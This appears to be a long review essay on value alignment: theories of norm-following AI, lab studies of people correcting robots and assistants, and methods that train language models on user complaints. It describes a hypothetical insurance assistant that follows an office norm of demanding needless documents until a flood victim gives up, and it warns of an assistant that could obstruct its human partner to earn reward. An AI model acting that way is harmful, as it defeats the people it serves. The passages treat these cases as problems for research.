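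In the quilt paper, Leibo and colleagues also reject a stronger hope for agreement, the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", which is the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would arrive at a single set of values. They find it in Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Without the convergence axiom, disagreement is normal, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a society together. Some readers objected that most alignment researchers are not looking for objective morality and only want an AI system to share a minimum of human goals, such as not killing people. The reply was that people in the field often treat the two aims as the same without noticing.

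The paper's account of stability raises a problem for situated consensus. Leibo and colleagues observe that people often obey rules they privately reject, because of coercion, self-interest or habit. Sanctions therefore show what a group enforces, which may differ from what its members endorse. A system that learns only from sanctions can learn a norm that the group has no consensus on.

### Groups overlap and conflict

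A setting may also contain more than one group. In the quilt paper's example, a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker follows the norms of one community, and the couple, who belong to another, suffer the consequences.

A dispute over facial recognition shows how this happens with an AI product. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) examines a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition system to search a database of arrest photographs for matches to members of Congress. The system wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that police should not use Rekognition. Amazon replied that the ACLU had produced more false matches by setting the confidence threshold below the level recommended for such a serious use.

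Amazon and the ACLU both wanted to protect people, but they understood protection differently. Amazon judged the system by the uses it had agreed with customers, while the ACLU judged it by the risk to anyone the police might misidentify. Knowing more about either group's norms wouldn't show whose norms should govern the system.

Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. The choice between them may still matter a great deal. A small improvement to one option would break a tie, but it doesn't settle a choice between options that are on a par. Dobbe and colleagues accuse Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield of assuming that a complete ranking of values exists and that a machine could learn it.

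That seems too harsh. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that individual preferences alone can't produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so society has to make collective judgements that will go against some people's values. They also expect courts to resolve ambiguous cases. But a court can end the Rekognition dispute without showing that one side's values ranked higher, and a system trained on the ruling could easily treat it as evidence of what people value when it may only have settled the dispute.

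### What a document leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their case for living norms on contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell had helped to develop CIRL, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and economist. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Such contracts are routinely impossible to write, for reasons that also apply to reward functions:

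- People can't foresee every circumstance.
- Working out and writing down more terms costs time and money.
- A court can't verify some facts, just as engineers can't yet turn some goals into a reward that a machine can learn.
- The parties may expect to renegotiate, or to let a third party fill the gaps, once they know more.

Implied terms let human contracts work even when they leave things out. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or feeling ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase.

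Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, a rule against breaking vases wouldn't be enough to guide a robot that carries boxes past one. The boxes might contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on normative resources outside the reward function.

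In *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield (2025) applies the argument to Constitutional AI. A constitution uses broad phrases such as "due process" so that it can last. It works because courts decide what those phrases mean, under rules about who may argue, what counts as evidence and how judges settle disagreements. A model trained only on the text learns the phrases but lacks the institutions that interpret them.

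Language models have made part of this argument less pressing. Leibo and colleagues point out that a model already encodes the knowledge that a stray phone probably belongs to someone and a sweet wrapper doesn't, and that developers can simply tell it to act like a human cleaner. The same knowledge should cover most vases. Such a model often lacks information about its setting, such as who is present and what they are trying to do.

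It may also lack information about changes since its training. A member of Hadfield's audience asked whether RLHF could extract norms from people's heads, since each person must have some model of them. Hadfield agreed that people have such models but said they have to keep updating them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, norms about wearing masks changed quickly and for many different reasons. Such changes are a reason to update an AI's information about norms often, which developers could do by revising a document. The case for reading norms directly is stronger for the norms of small groups and for implicit norms, which developers are unlikely to write down.

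### Reading a norm and following it

Hadfield calls the ability to work out the norms of an unfamiliar group "normative competence". A person who joined any human community could learn what it approved of by watching its members, especially what they punish. They would also have to learn "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield argues that enforcing these rules still helps to maintain a group's normative order. Her laboratory is studying whether AI agents learn a new group's rules better when they attend to punishment.

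Knowing a norm doesn't give a machine a reason to comply, since the prospect of losing a job or a friend doesn't deter a robot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building in a substitute for guilt by subtracting from the reward whenever the system predicts that the community would judge an action wrongful. The system then depends on its own predictions. If it has confidently learned the wrong norm, it has little reason to ask, like the overconfident machine in the off-switch game.

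A system can also follow a norm exactly and fail to serve its purpose. Any citizen may write to a legislator, and the practice works partly because letters take time to write. An AI agent could send ten thousand letters without breaking a rule. Critics of norm-based alignment argue that norms suit agents with human habits and limits, and might fail among agents that lack them.

Some defenders of a contractualist approach, which aligns AI with terms that people could justify to one another, respond to this objection by distinguishing three levels of compliance. A system can obey the wording of a norm, supply its unstated terms as the box carrier does, or act on its purpose and help people revise the norm when it no longer serves that purpose. The system would propose revisions, and people would decide whether to adopt them. These defenders also expect AI to assist humans in existing roles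 for some time, so norms could adjust gradually. They admit that the objection becomes serious if AI agents quickly take over much of the economy.

One critic said that a system that followed norms without acting on their purposes would behave so badly that all the benefit must come from understanding those purposes. That seems right for cases like the letters, and it makes learning norms more like learning values, because a system can't know why people limit lobbying without knowing what they are trying to protect.

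A very capable system might be able to ignore sanctions. Leibo and colleagues consider this possibility in the quilt paper and call for decentralised feedback that grows stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain how to build it. They also want to keep power divided so that no person, company or AI system can ignore everyone else. That aim is sensible, but it assumes that existing institutions can still restrain the system.

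Another member of Hadfield's audience worried that institutions staffed by AI agents would depend less on people and drift away from what people want. Hadfield replied that AI systems can be aligned with human institutions without voting or sitting as judges in them, and proposed using juries of ordinary people to assess AI behaviour. But she accepted the historical parallel with companies, which gained legal rights that let them influence politics. In her view, societies have failed to build institutions that control companies.

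### A workplace norm that harms an outsider

The step from reading a group's norms to following them is hardest to defend when the group agrees on something harmful. In a hypothetical insurance claims office, staff expect one another to answer every expensive claim by asking for another document, whether or not they need it. Nobody has written this down, but colleagues mock anyone who pays promptly, and the manager gives that person worse shifts. The company installs an AI assistant that learns from the office's letters and corrections. A woman whose kitchen has flooded sends photographs of the damage, and the assistant asks for the original receipt for her cooker. She can't find it and abandons the claim.

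The norm is local, the group enforces it and no document contains it. By the argument for situated consensus, the assistant did its job.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could answer that the office is only part of the relevant community. The company is also subject to contract law and public expectations of fair dealing, and a court might well treat a pointless request as a breach. An assistant that predicted the court's judgement would pay the claim. This answer works as long as the wider society condemns the practice. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that society may not, since whole societies once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that women do more than their share of unrewarding tasks at work, partly because colleagues ask them more often. Norms can therefore be unfair to members of a group as well as to outsiders.

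The quilt paper would let communities customise their systems only within broader social limits, and would divide authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. For example, the company that supplies the underlying model could forbid misleading letters even if the office wanted them. That rule would protect the woman, but it is a fixed specification from outside the group, and the theory needs such rules when the local consensus is bad.

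Dobbe and colleagues would give her a way to object. They want channels for dissent while developers design, train and deploy a system, and the option of not building it if dissent persists. After deployment, people need "exit", the ability to leave, or "voice", the ability to press for change. Exit is of little use to someone whose kitchen has already flooded, so voice matters more here. Arzberger and colleagues warn that even a process meant to build consensus can marginalise minorities and reinforce existing power, so inviting claimants to a meeting that the insurer controls might achieve very little.

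The weight the office's agreement deserves depends on its purpose, which might be to provide evidence of what is right. Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that democratic institutions can combine knowledge from people in different positions. Hadfield cites research suggesting that groups reach better decisions when their members exchange and criticise reasons. By that standard the office's agreement is weak evidence, because its members share an interest in paying less and nobody has heard from a claimant.

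A contractualist might instead say that the right kind of agreement makes a rule right. In one version, a rule is right only if no one affected could reasonably reject it, and the woman clearly could reject this one. But the test concerns what people could justify to one another, so observing the office's present norms can't show whether a rule passes. Actual votes are a poor substitute because, as one critic pointed out, a majority of 60% might approve of exploiting the other 40%, while a requirement of unanimity might never settle anything.

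Chang's work suggests a smaller role for actual agreement. When options are on a par, people can create a reason for one by committing to it. The office could decide in this way whether its letters should be formal or friendly, and the assistant should then follow the decision. Asking for useless documents is not such a choice, because it misleads someone who had no part in making it.

Agreement can also help people live with disagreement, as it does in the quilt paper. The insurer and the woman can accept an ombudsman's ruling without sharing an idea of fairness. On this view, the assistant should tell her she can appeal, and it should keep an accurate record and report the pattern of requests to someone with authority over the office. These duties are specific enough to build into a system, and they don't require it to decide who is right. They protect her only if the ombudsman is independent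 and she has time to appeal.

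## Laboratory experiments with people correcting a machine as it works

Assistance games and theories of norms both assume that people can communicate a correction to a machine, and that the machine will draw the right conclusion from it. Laboratory experiments test these assumptions on a small scale. Typically, one person works with one machine for about an hour towards a goal the researchers have chosen, so the researchers can check how much of the goal the machine has inferred.

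### Early experiments with fruit and robot arms

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained an assistant to play a fruit-collecting game with a partner. The two players move around a small grid with lemons and plums on it. They gain a point for each piece of the right fruit they collect and lose one for each piece of the wrong fruit. Only the partner knows which fruit is right, and the players can't talk, so the assistant has to find out by watching where its partner goes.

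During training the partner was another AI agent, and the two learned to exchange information through movement. In a variant where the players could see only the squares next to them, the assistant learned to prompt its partner for information by moving into view. The partner then took a further step closer only if the assistant should collect the object.

Ten people then took the partner's place, each playing 20 games with the assistant and 20 without. Their average score was 4.2 with it and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. Excluding those games, the average was 4.7, about what the assistant scored with its training partner, so people and assistant coordinated well once the assistant knew the goal. The losses came when the assistant misread people who didn't move as its training partner had. This is a small, real example of a theoretical problem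 with assistance games, which is that the assistant's model of the human can be wrong.

People can correct a physical robot's movement by pushing it. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot arm carried a cup while following the wrong objective, for example by passing too close to the person, and participants had to push it onto a better path. The researchers compared an arm that only yielded to the push, and so would need the same push next time, with one that used the push as evidence about what the person wanted.

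One push on a robot may not be enough to convey a complicated preference. Earlier methods learned from each push separately, or waited until the task ended and learned from the final path. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for interpreting the pushes together during the task. The method allows for people who weigh immediate improvement against better performance later. In remote and in-person experiments, users conveyed their objective best when the robot learned from the whole sequence of pushes.

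### The scout game

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, gave people a much more limited way to communicate with the machine. The participant commands three robot scouts that must cross an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can pursue four goals on the way: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring the map and collecting gold. The participant's screen shows how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100. The scouts can't see these weights and start with an estimate of 25% for each.

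In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, which the participant accepts or rejects. A scout follows an accepted route as far as it can. After a rejection, it revises its estimate of the weights and takes a new route without asking again, because repeated proposals would have let the participant steer it directly.

The scouts first take the feedback literally. Let *θ* be their current estimate of the four weights. The probability that the participant accepts the route *τᵢ* proposed by scout *i* is

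$$P(\text{accept } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta_1\, \theta \cdot f(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta_1\, \theta \cdot f(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta_1\, \theta \cdot f(\neg \tau_i)}}$$

where *f*(*τᵢ*) measures how far team plans that include the route advance each goal, and *f*(¬*τᵢ*) does the same for plans that leave it out. The number *β*₁ sets how reliably people accept the better option. If the participant accepts a detour to a suspicious device, the scouts shift weight towards investigating devices, since that makes the acceptance more likely under the formula.

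They then consider why the participant chose this feedback over the alternatives. Three accept-or-reject decisions allow eight possible replies. A participant who knows that the scouts are learning will tend to pick the reply that moves their estimate closest to the truth. The full update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2 \eta^2 \left( g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g(m')] \right)$$

Here *m* is the participant's reply, *g*(*m*) is the direction in which its literal meaning pushes the estimate, and *η* is the step size. The expectation averages over the replies *m*′ that a helpful participant might have sent, and *β*₂ sets how strongly the scouts assume that the participant is trying to teach. The scouts then adjust the weights to keep their total at 100%.

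Suppose a reply, taken literally, would raise the weight on time by 10 percentage points, while the replies a helpful participant might have sent would raise it by 6 points on average. The participant chose an unusually strong hint, so the scouts raise the weight further, in proportion to the 4-point difference. Judging which replies are helpful requires the true weights, which the scouts don't know, so they use their estimate after the literal step instead.

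Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned 135 students to three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason for each one, for example that the route was among the best for saving time. The third saw a fuller explanation that included drawbacks, such as less exploration and less gold. Participants gave feedback in an average of about 16 rounds.

The researchers scored the scouts by comparing the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of goals, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Ignoring ties, the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. They did clearly better with either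 kind of explanation than with none, but the difference between brief and full explanations was not statistically significant.

The scouts' estimates levelled off after about four rounds, a quarter of the way through the game. Yuan and colleagues present this as fast, stable learning, but it also means the remaining dozen rounds of feedback did little to correct the pairs still in the wrong order.

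Participants also had to estimate what the scouts currently believed. Their estimates levelled off halfway through the game with full explanations and after three quarters with brief ones. Participants who saw only proposals didn't improve. Full explanations therefore helped people understand the machine better than brief ones did, but didn't help them teach it better. The eight possible replies may have been too coarse to convey what participants had learned.

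Explanations had no significant effect on trust, which the researchers measured by asking participants how confident they were in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this was partly because participants had little reason to distrust scouts that always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake.

All three groups used the same learning rule, so the experiment isolates the effect of explanations but can't show whether the second, teaching-aware step of the update helped. Of the 167 students who passed the introductory test, 19 failed attention checks. The researchers removed another 13 because their alignment scores were outliers, including seven from the full-explanation group. Removing people because of the outcome under study tends to make groups look more uniform than they are.

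The study's most important limit is that the researchers gave participants their values, drawn at random from seven sets of weights. A participant could check at any moment whether time mattered more than gold. The study therefore tests whether people can transmit known values through a narrow channel, not whether interaction helps them discover what they value. Yet the difficulty of knowing one's values beforehand is one of the main reasons for aligning machines through interaction.

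### AssistanceZero

In AssistanceZero, Laidlaw and colleagues scaled the assistance game to about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier work had used fewer than 20. A person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees the plan of the house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the person's actions. Both earn +1 when placing or removing a block brings the structure closer to the plan, and −1 when it takes the structure further away.

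Standard reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats those that earn reward, produced an assistant that built nothing useful. Early in training most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own correct blocks, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

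AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and who is winning. An assistant that can't see the blueprint doesn't know what a move is worth or what the person will do next, so it has to predict both:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game and estimates, for each position in the grid, the probability that each type of block belongs there.
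2. The same network predicts the person's next action. It also suggests promising actions for the assistant and estimates how well the rest of the game will go.
3. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate many possible continuations, and scores each action by its average reward over the goals that are still plausible.
4. It acts, observes what the person does and updates its predictions.
5. During training, the network learns from the results of the search, the person's actual moves and the true blueprint, which the researchers reveal for this purpose.

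Suppose the network gives a 70% probability that a stone block belongs in an empty position. If the assistant looks only one step ahead, the expected value of placing stone is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so it should build. At 40%, the expected value is −0.2, so it should wait or do something else. If the assistant has built the walls too tall and the person breaks one of the top blocks, lower walls become much more probable, and removing the other blocks in the row becomes worthwhile. The assistant did this although nobody had programmed a rule for corrections.

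Training required far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several ways of imitating them. Models that maximised the reward predicted real people badly and built too fast. Models that only copied recorded actions were too slow, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes where people finished 95%. Combining copying with planning raised this to 91%. Practising with models of this combined kind also produced the best assistants, while practising with the reward-maximising models produced the worst. This supports the theoretical warning that an assistant that assumes people are perfectly rational will misread them.

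The main comparison was between AssistanceZero and an assistant trained by imitation, the way developers train a language model before applying RLHF. The imitation assistant first learned to predict the builder's actions from 10,000 simulated games, then to copy a human expert who had helped in nine of the recorded sessions. When each assistant helped a simulated person who needed 245 building actions when working alone, the imitation assistant saved the person about 4 actions and AssistanceZero saved about 65. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house itself, while the imitation assistant built 3%.

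In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times, the first time for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order and without being told which assistant was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the helpfulness of the imitation assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero removed several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

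These results make assistance games look practical for far larger problems than before. They are weaker evidence that the method beats the usual way of training assistants, because AssistanceZero was trained to help in simulation with a score for every block, while the assistant it was compared with learned by copying nine sessions of expert help. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out a full RLHF comparison, because raters would have had to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is better than a step up.

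They propose a version for chatbots in which each message counts as an action and a language model plays the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) similarly uses an assistant that can ask a question or act and let the user correct it. The user is again a language model, prompted with a hidden intention. The researchers deliberately made this simulated user different from the assistant's own model of users, which makes the test harder than if the two matched, but the test doesn't show how real users would respond.

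### Correcting what a word means

In both the scout game and the building task, everyone agrees on what the goals mean. The scouts, for example, already know what counts as gold. Requests to a chatbot or a design tool often use vaguer words, which the person and the system may interpret differently.

*Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and less text. If the person replies that the result is too childish, the system might change the colours and leave the crowded text alone. The word "clear" can also be misread, because its meaning depends on who will read the poster and from how far away.

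Their remedy is to let people correct the interpretation as well as the output. The system would show which features it associates with the word, what it takes each to require and which matter most. The person could then respond in three ways:

- **Change the information.** "This will be viewed from across a school hallway" gives the system a reason to enlarge the text.
- **Change how the system reasons.** The person can ask it to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party.
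- **Change the interpretation directly.** The person can add a missing feature, or put readability above novelty.

The two sides can stop the exchange once any remaining difference in what they mean by "clear" no longer affects the task.

In another example, a teacher asks a system for quiz questions about a textbook passage, and the questions miss the passage's main point. The system might show that it measures importance by how often a term appears. The teacher could then remove that criterion and give more weight to causes and effects, instead of generating new questions until one happens to be good.

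*Alignment Games* is a conceptual framework and reports no experiment. The quiz example reinterprets a problem users had with an earlier system, and Subramonyam and colleagues acknowledge that the misunderstanding they describe may not have caused the problem. They also warn that the interpretation a system displays may not match what drives its output. If it doesn't, the teacher could carefully correct a list that barely influences the questions.

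Participants in the scout game used sliders to report what they thought the scouts believed, but the scouts never saw those answers. Letting participants set the scouts' weights with the same sliders would have made the task trivial, because the true weights were on the screen. The proposal for editable interpretations therefore needs testing with people who have only a rough idea of what they want.

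### Inferred values, task success, effort and trust

Success on one measure is weak evidence of success on the others. Yuan and colleagues measured how well the scouts inferred values, but left the effect on task performance for later work. Woodward and colleagues measured the score, which rose even though the assistant sometimes pursued the wrong goal. Laidlaw and colleagues measured effort and perceived helpfulness. An assistant can save a person effort without understanding much, since digging out a house's foundation requires little knowledge of the plan.

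Whether a robot gains trust by adapting to a person's values depends partly on how good its first estimate of those values is. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports two studies in which a robot adapted to each person's values during a joint task. When the robot started with a well-informed estimate, adapting did not seem to improve trust or team performance. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the robot lacked a good starting estimate, and adapting improved both trust and how well people thought the robot performed. Simulations in the second paper also suggest that shared values matter for trust mainly when the task is risky. That fits the scout game, where little could go wrong.

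Together, these results suggest that correction during use helps most when developers know little about the user. If a product's default behaviour already suits most people, the average benefit may be small, even if it is large for the few people the default suits badly.

### Cooperative participants and borrowed goals

Newer studies still tend to assign participants their goals. *CRED* (2026) had participants teach a robot by choosing between pairs of possible routes, and instructed them to prefer routes that avoided electronics or asphalt. The researchers suggest that a few outlying results may have come from people who didn't follow the instructions. A design like this has to count such choices as errors, even if the participant preferred the other route.

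*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) studies agents that remember preferences from one session to the next. It gave participants a list of preferences to enforce but let them add their own. The whole study took about an hour and a half, with three sessions in each of four conditions, so it can test whether an agent remembers a preference but is too short to show what happens when the person outgrows it.

Some experiments let people keep their own priorities. In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), the person and the robot each have their own reward function, and neither is the correct one. The robot infers the person's preferences from the actions they choose. This is more realistic, but because the researchers don't know the person's true values, they can't directly check whether the robot inferred them correctly. They can still study the effect on trust.

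Participants in these studies also had good reasons to cooperate. They had volunteered, they knew that correcting the machine was their job, and Yuan and colleagues excluded those who stopped paying attention. Users at work may be tired or in a hurry, and may accept a poor proposal because rejecting it takes effort. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the consequences in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, where they varied how consistently a simulated person chose good actions. When the choices were close to random, the robot's estimate of the person's values never settled. But the robot learned more from a somewhat less rational person than from the most rational one, perhaps because a person who always takes the best action has fewer chances to do something informative.

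Short tasks with a fixed goal also give the machine no opportunity to change what the person wants. The builder's blueprint stays the same whatever the assistant does, and the reward depends on the blueprint, so pleasing the builder doesn't increase the assistant's reward. In the scout game, approval did affect the machine in one way. After each round, participants rated their satisfaction with the proposals and explanations, and the system used these ratings to choose the form and emphasis of later explanations. The content still came from the scouts' actual estimates, so a low rating couldn't make an explanation false, but it could influence what the explanation left out.

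## Training language models on corrections found in user conversations

The volunteers in the laboratory experiments knew that their job was to correct the machine, whereas people who use a chatbot correct it to get a better answer for their own purposes. A model could therefore learn things from their messages that no laboratory task covers. But users rarely say which words were wrong or whether their complaint would apply to anyone else, and many follow-up messages aren't complaints.

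Developers began with tidier data than user conversations, collecting new judgements from paid raters at regular intervals. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two answers at every turn. Anthropic used their choices for RLHF, and about once a week it gave the crowdworkers the newly trained model and repeated the process.

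The repetition matters because a reward model learns from the answers of an early policy. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the reward model's scores can stop matching human preferences once the policy produces much better answers than the ones the reward model learned from. To check that fresh comparisons helped because they were fresh, and not just because there were more of them, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers and another on the same number drawn equally from three successive generations of models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

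Later methods do without paid raters and try to learn from what users themselves write when an answer lets them down.

### How a reply becomes a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a method that needs neither raters nor a reward model. A language model can often work out what was wrong with its answer after seeing a user's complaint. The method trains the model to answer the original request as it would have if it had already seen the complaint. This is a form of self-distillation, in which a model with extra information acts as teacher to the same model without it.

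1. The user makes a request and the model answers. The system records the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer.
2. The user replies.
3. The system adds the reply to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. It doesn't generate a new answer. It makes the model recalculate the probability of each token in the old one.
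4. For each token, the system takes the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.
5. Training makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more likely and tokens with a negative log-ratio less likely.

In symbols, the signal for token *i* is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where *x* is the conversation up to and including the request, *o* is the user's reply, *yᵢ* is the token and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it.

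In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." If the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.06, the log-ratio is ln(0.06/0.6) ≈ −2.3, and training makes the comma much less likely. If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.80 to 0.88, its log-ratio is about +0.1, and training reinforces it slightly. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have penalised the correct word along with the unwanted ones. The update applies to the original request without the objection, so the model should learn to stop after one word the first time.

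Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at the signal in 24 sample conversations. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative values. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the values stayed close to zero, so the model learned almost nothing from the change of subject. Occasionally a change of subject produced weakly positive values, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and moves on could count as mildly satisfied.

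### When the method would maximise the user's hidden reward

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the method to the usual aim of maximising a reward that only the user knows. The connection depends on two assumptions, which they call "clearly idealized":

- **The user's reply reflects their reward.** The probability of reply *o* to answer *y* is proportional to *p*(*o* | *x*) *e*^*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*). Here *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability of the reply before taking the answer into account, and *r* is the user's reward. Replies that bring more reward are exponentially more likely.
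- **The model treats the reply as evidence, following Bayes' rule.** The probability it gives to an answer after the reply is proportional to its original probability times the probability that this answer would have drawn this reply.

Averaged over the replies the user might send, the log-ratio for a whole answer is then

$$r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

where *r*(*x*, *y*) is the average reward from the answer and *Z* is the term that makes the probabilities of the replies add up to 1.

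Because *Z* also depends on the answer, a higher log-ratio means a higher reward only when *Z* is about the same for the answers being compared. Suppose one answer is worth 5 to the user whatever they reply, and another is worth 1. Log *Z* is then 5 for the better answer and 1 for the worse one, so the log-ratio averages 0 for both and the method can't tell them apart. The derivation gives a reason to expect that the method might work, but it is far from a guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal how it is linked to values, and here the assumption about replies supplies that link.

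### Results on real conversations

The main experiments used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat, which is a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. WildFeedback contains the roughly 3% of conversations in which users seem to express dissatisfaction or ask for changes. Kleine Buening and colleagues used the 14,000 of these that contained a follow-up message. They yielded about 50,000 interactions, each consisting of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's reply.

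They tested four small open models before and after training them. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to compare answers to general requests with a reference model's answers, correcting for length. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. The hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 cover maths and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
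|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. The largest, for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval 2.0, came with a drop in performance on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best with models that can reliably interpret a user's reply, which makes sense because the model acts as its own teacher.

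The users in these conversations were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the four models learned from complaints about other models' answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers directly lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, which suggests that the models did not improve simply by absorbing them. Selecting conversations rich in feedback helped Qwen3-8B, which scored 51.9 on AlpacaEval and 14.0 on hard prompts, compared with 50.7 and 13.4 when it was trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat.

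*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, August 2026) reports a less favourable outside test of the method on MemoryBench, which measures how well a system uses past feedback on new requests. Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7. A simulated user provides the feedback in this benchmark, so the results don't contradict the gains on real conversations, but they suggest that those gains depend on the model and the data.

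### Deciding which corrections apply to everyone

Kleine Buening and colleagues expect a model trained on one user's request for a formal email to write work emails more formally in future. This might suit that user but not someone writing to a close colleague.

Li and colleagues try to separate corrections that should apply generally from those that shouldn't. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into single points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A point is a "fix" if every good answer to the request must satisfy it, as when the user corrects a factual error. It is a "spec" if it picks out one kind of good answer, such as an explanation that uses a kitchen analogy. Anything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, is "null" and has no effect on training.

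Fixes change the model's default behaviour for everyone, through a version of self-distillation. Specs train a separate component that takes a request and a draft answer and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement. In real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as fixes, 43% as specs and 38% as null.

On MemoryBench, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and Ministral3-14B from 49.8 to 53.2. When Li and colleagues used the same training for fixes and specs, Ministral3-14B reached only 51.1. Removing the second component's examples of drafts that needed no change lowered the model's IFEval score from 69.7 to 57.6, probably because the component kept altering answers that already met the instructions. However, the model being trained sorts the corrections itself, so if it mistakes one person's taste for a requirement, it learns to follow that taste by default.

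Keeping a description of each user outside the model's weights is another way to avoid imposing one user's taste on others. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) maintains a set of hypotheses about what a user prefers and gives them to both teacher and student, but only the teacher gets the user's next message. Training then teaches the model to act on a description of a user, which can differ from person to person.

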